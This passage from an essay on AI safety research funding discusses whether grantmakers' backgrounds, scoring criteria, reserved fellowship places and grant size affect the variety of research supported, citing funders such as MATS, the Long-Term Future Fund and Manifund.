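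The counting method adds some uncertainty. Green-Lowe divided managers' time between research and advocacy but classified most people in governance by job title, so a "policy analyst" who spends half the week briefing congressional staff would count as a researcher. Green-Lowe also had a stake in the answer, since advocacy groups like the Center for AI Policy depend on these funders. The numbers cover only governance, so they can't show whether former interpretability researchers favour interpretability over theory.

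The Survival and Flourishing Fund could test the idea because it has each recommender's spending plan. If recommenders with a background in theory consistently gave more to theory projects than their colleagues did in the same round, that would be much better evidence than a comparison of two ratios. It still wouldn't prove bias, because specialists may recognize good work that others miss.

Green-Lowe looked up the careers of grantmaking staff at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Such foundations often score applications against written criteria, each worth a set number of points. Green-Lowe wants AI safety funders to do the same, with freedom to depart from the score if they explain why. A funder could award points for work on neglected problems. Outsiders could also see from the criteria how much the funder valued variety, which is hard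 to tell from a single overall score.

### Does the method of allocation explain the pattern?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved in the same direction without needing a grant panel's approval, so changing how philanthropists allocate grants wouldn't directly affect them. The attraction of company jobs therefore explains at least part of any lack of variety. Outside the companies, who the judges are seems to matter more than whether they decide together.

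The number of independent decisions can overstate the variety of research that gets support. Nanda, for example, leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has supervised about 50 MATS alumni, and gave away more money than most regrantors on Manifund's platform. Many of these choices didn't need anyone else's agreement. But a change in Nanda's view of an approach can affect a company's research, a large group of newcomers and a regranting budget at once. Adding more mentors and regrantors with similar views would increase the number of people making decisions without adding much variety.

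A central body can instead set aside money or places for a neglected area. MATS does this on a small scale when it accepts some lower-rated mentors for the sake of diversity. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $305,000 to PIBBSS, a new fellowship that would connect people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors (*December 2021*, 2021). One proposed subject was the connection between evolution and AI safety. The mentors still chose the projects, so the fund paid for variety without deciding which unusual idea was best.

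MATS now also runs a residency for researchers with their own long-term agendas. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists up to 30 places a year, lasting 6 to 24 months, with salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. If the average stay is a year, salaries for all 30 places would total $4.7 million to $8.6 million. The residency addresses two of Braun's concerns, low pay and the need for early results, although a resident may still earn far less than at an AI company. Its advisors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and government institutes, so it may be better at giving more time to researchers the field already knows than at finding people whose ideas it has overlooked.

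Reserved places also have a drawback. If a programme sets aside five places for theory and only two strong theorists apply, it must leave three empty, fill them with weaker candidates or return them to the general pool. Returning them is probably best. Filling every reserved place regardless of quality would meet the programme's target for variety but add projects that are unlikely to succeed.

### A few large grants or many small ones?

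Other sciences have a longer record of testing whether to concentrate money on a few researchers or spread it among many. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely. Many of the empirical studies also found that output per dollar stayed the same or fell as grants got larger.

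Suppose that doubling a $1 million grant raises its output by 60 percent. Two $1 million grants to equally good teams would then produce 25 percent more than one $2 million grant, because together they produce 2 times the output of a single $1 million grant rather than 1.6 times. This gain depends on finding a second team as good as the first, and an alignment funder can't assume that one exists.

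Most of this evidence measures output by publications and citations, and it may not apply to alignment projects that need a minimum amount of computing power or a large engineering team. Such projects would achieve little with half the money. Results from other sciences apply best to research that a few people can do cheaply, such as theory, and less well to experiments on the largest AI models.

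Funding more teams doesn't guarantee a wider range of ideas, and a central funder can also support many teams. The UK AI Security Institute divided its Alignment Project money among 60 projects in a single central selection, while five Manifund regrantors, each free to choose anything, all backed Forethought.
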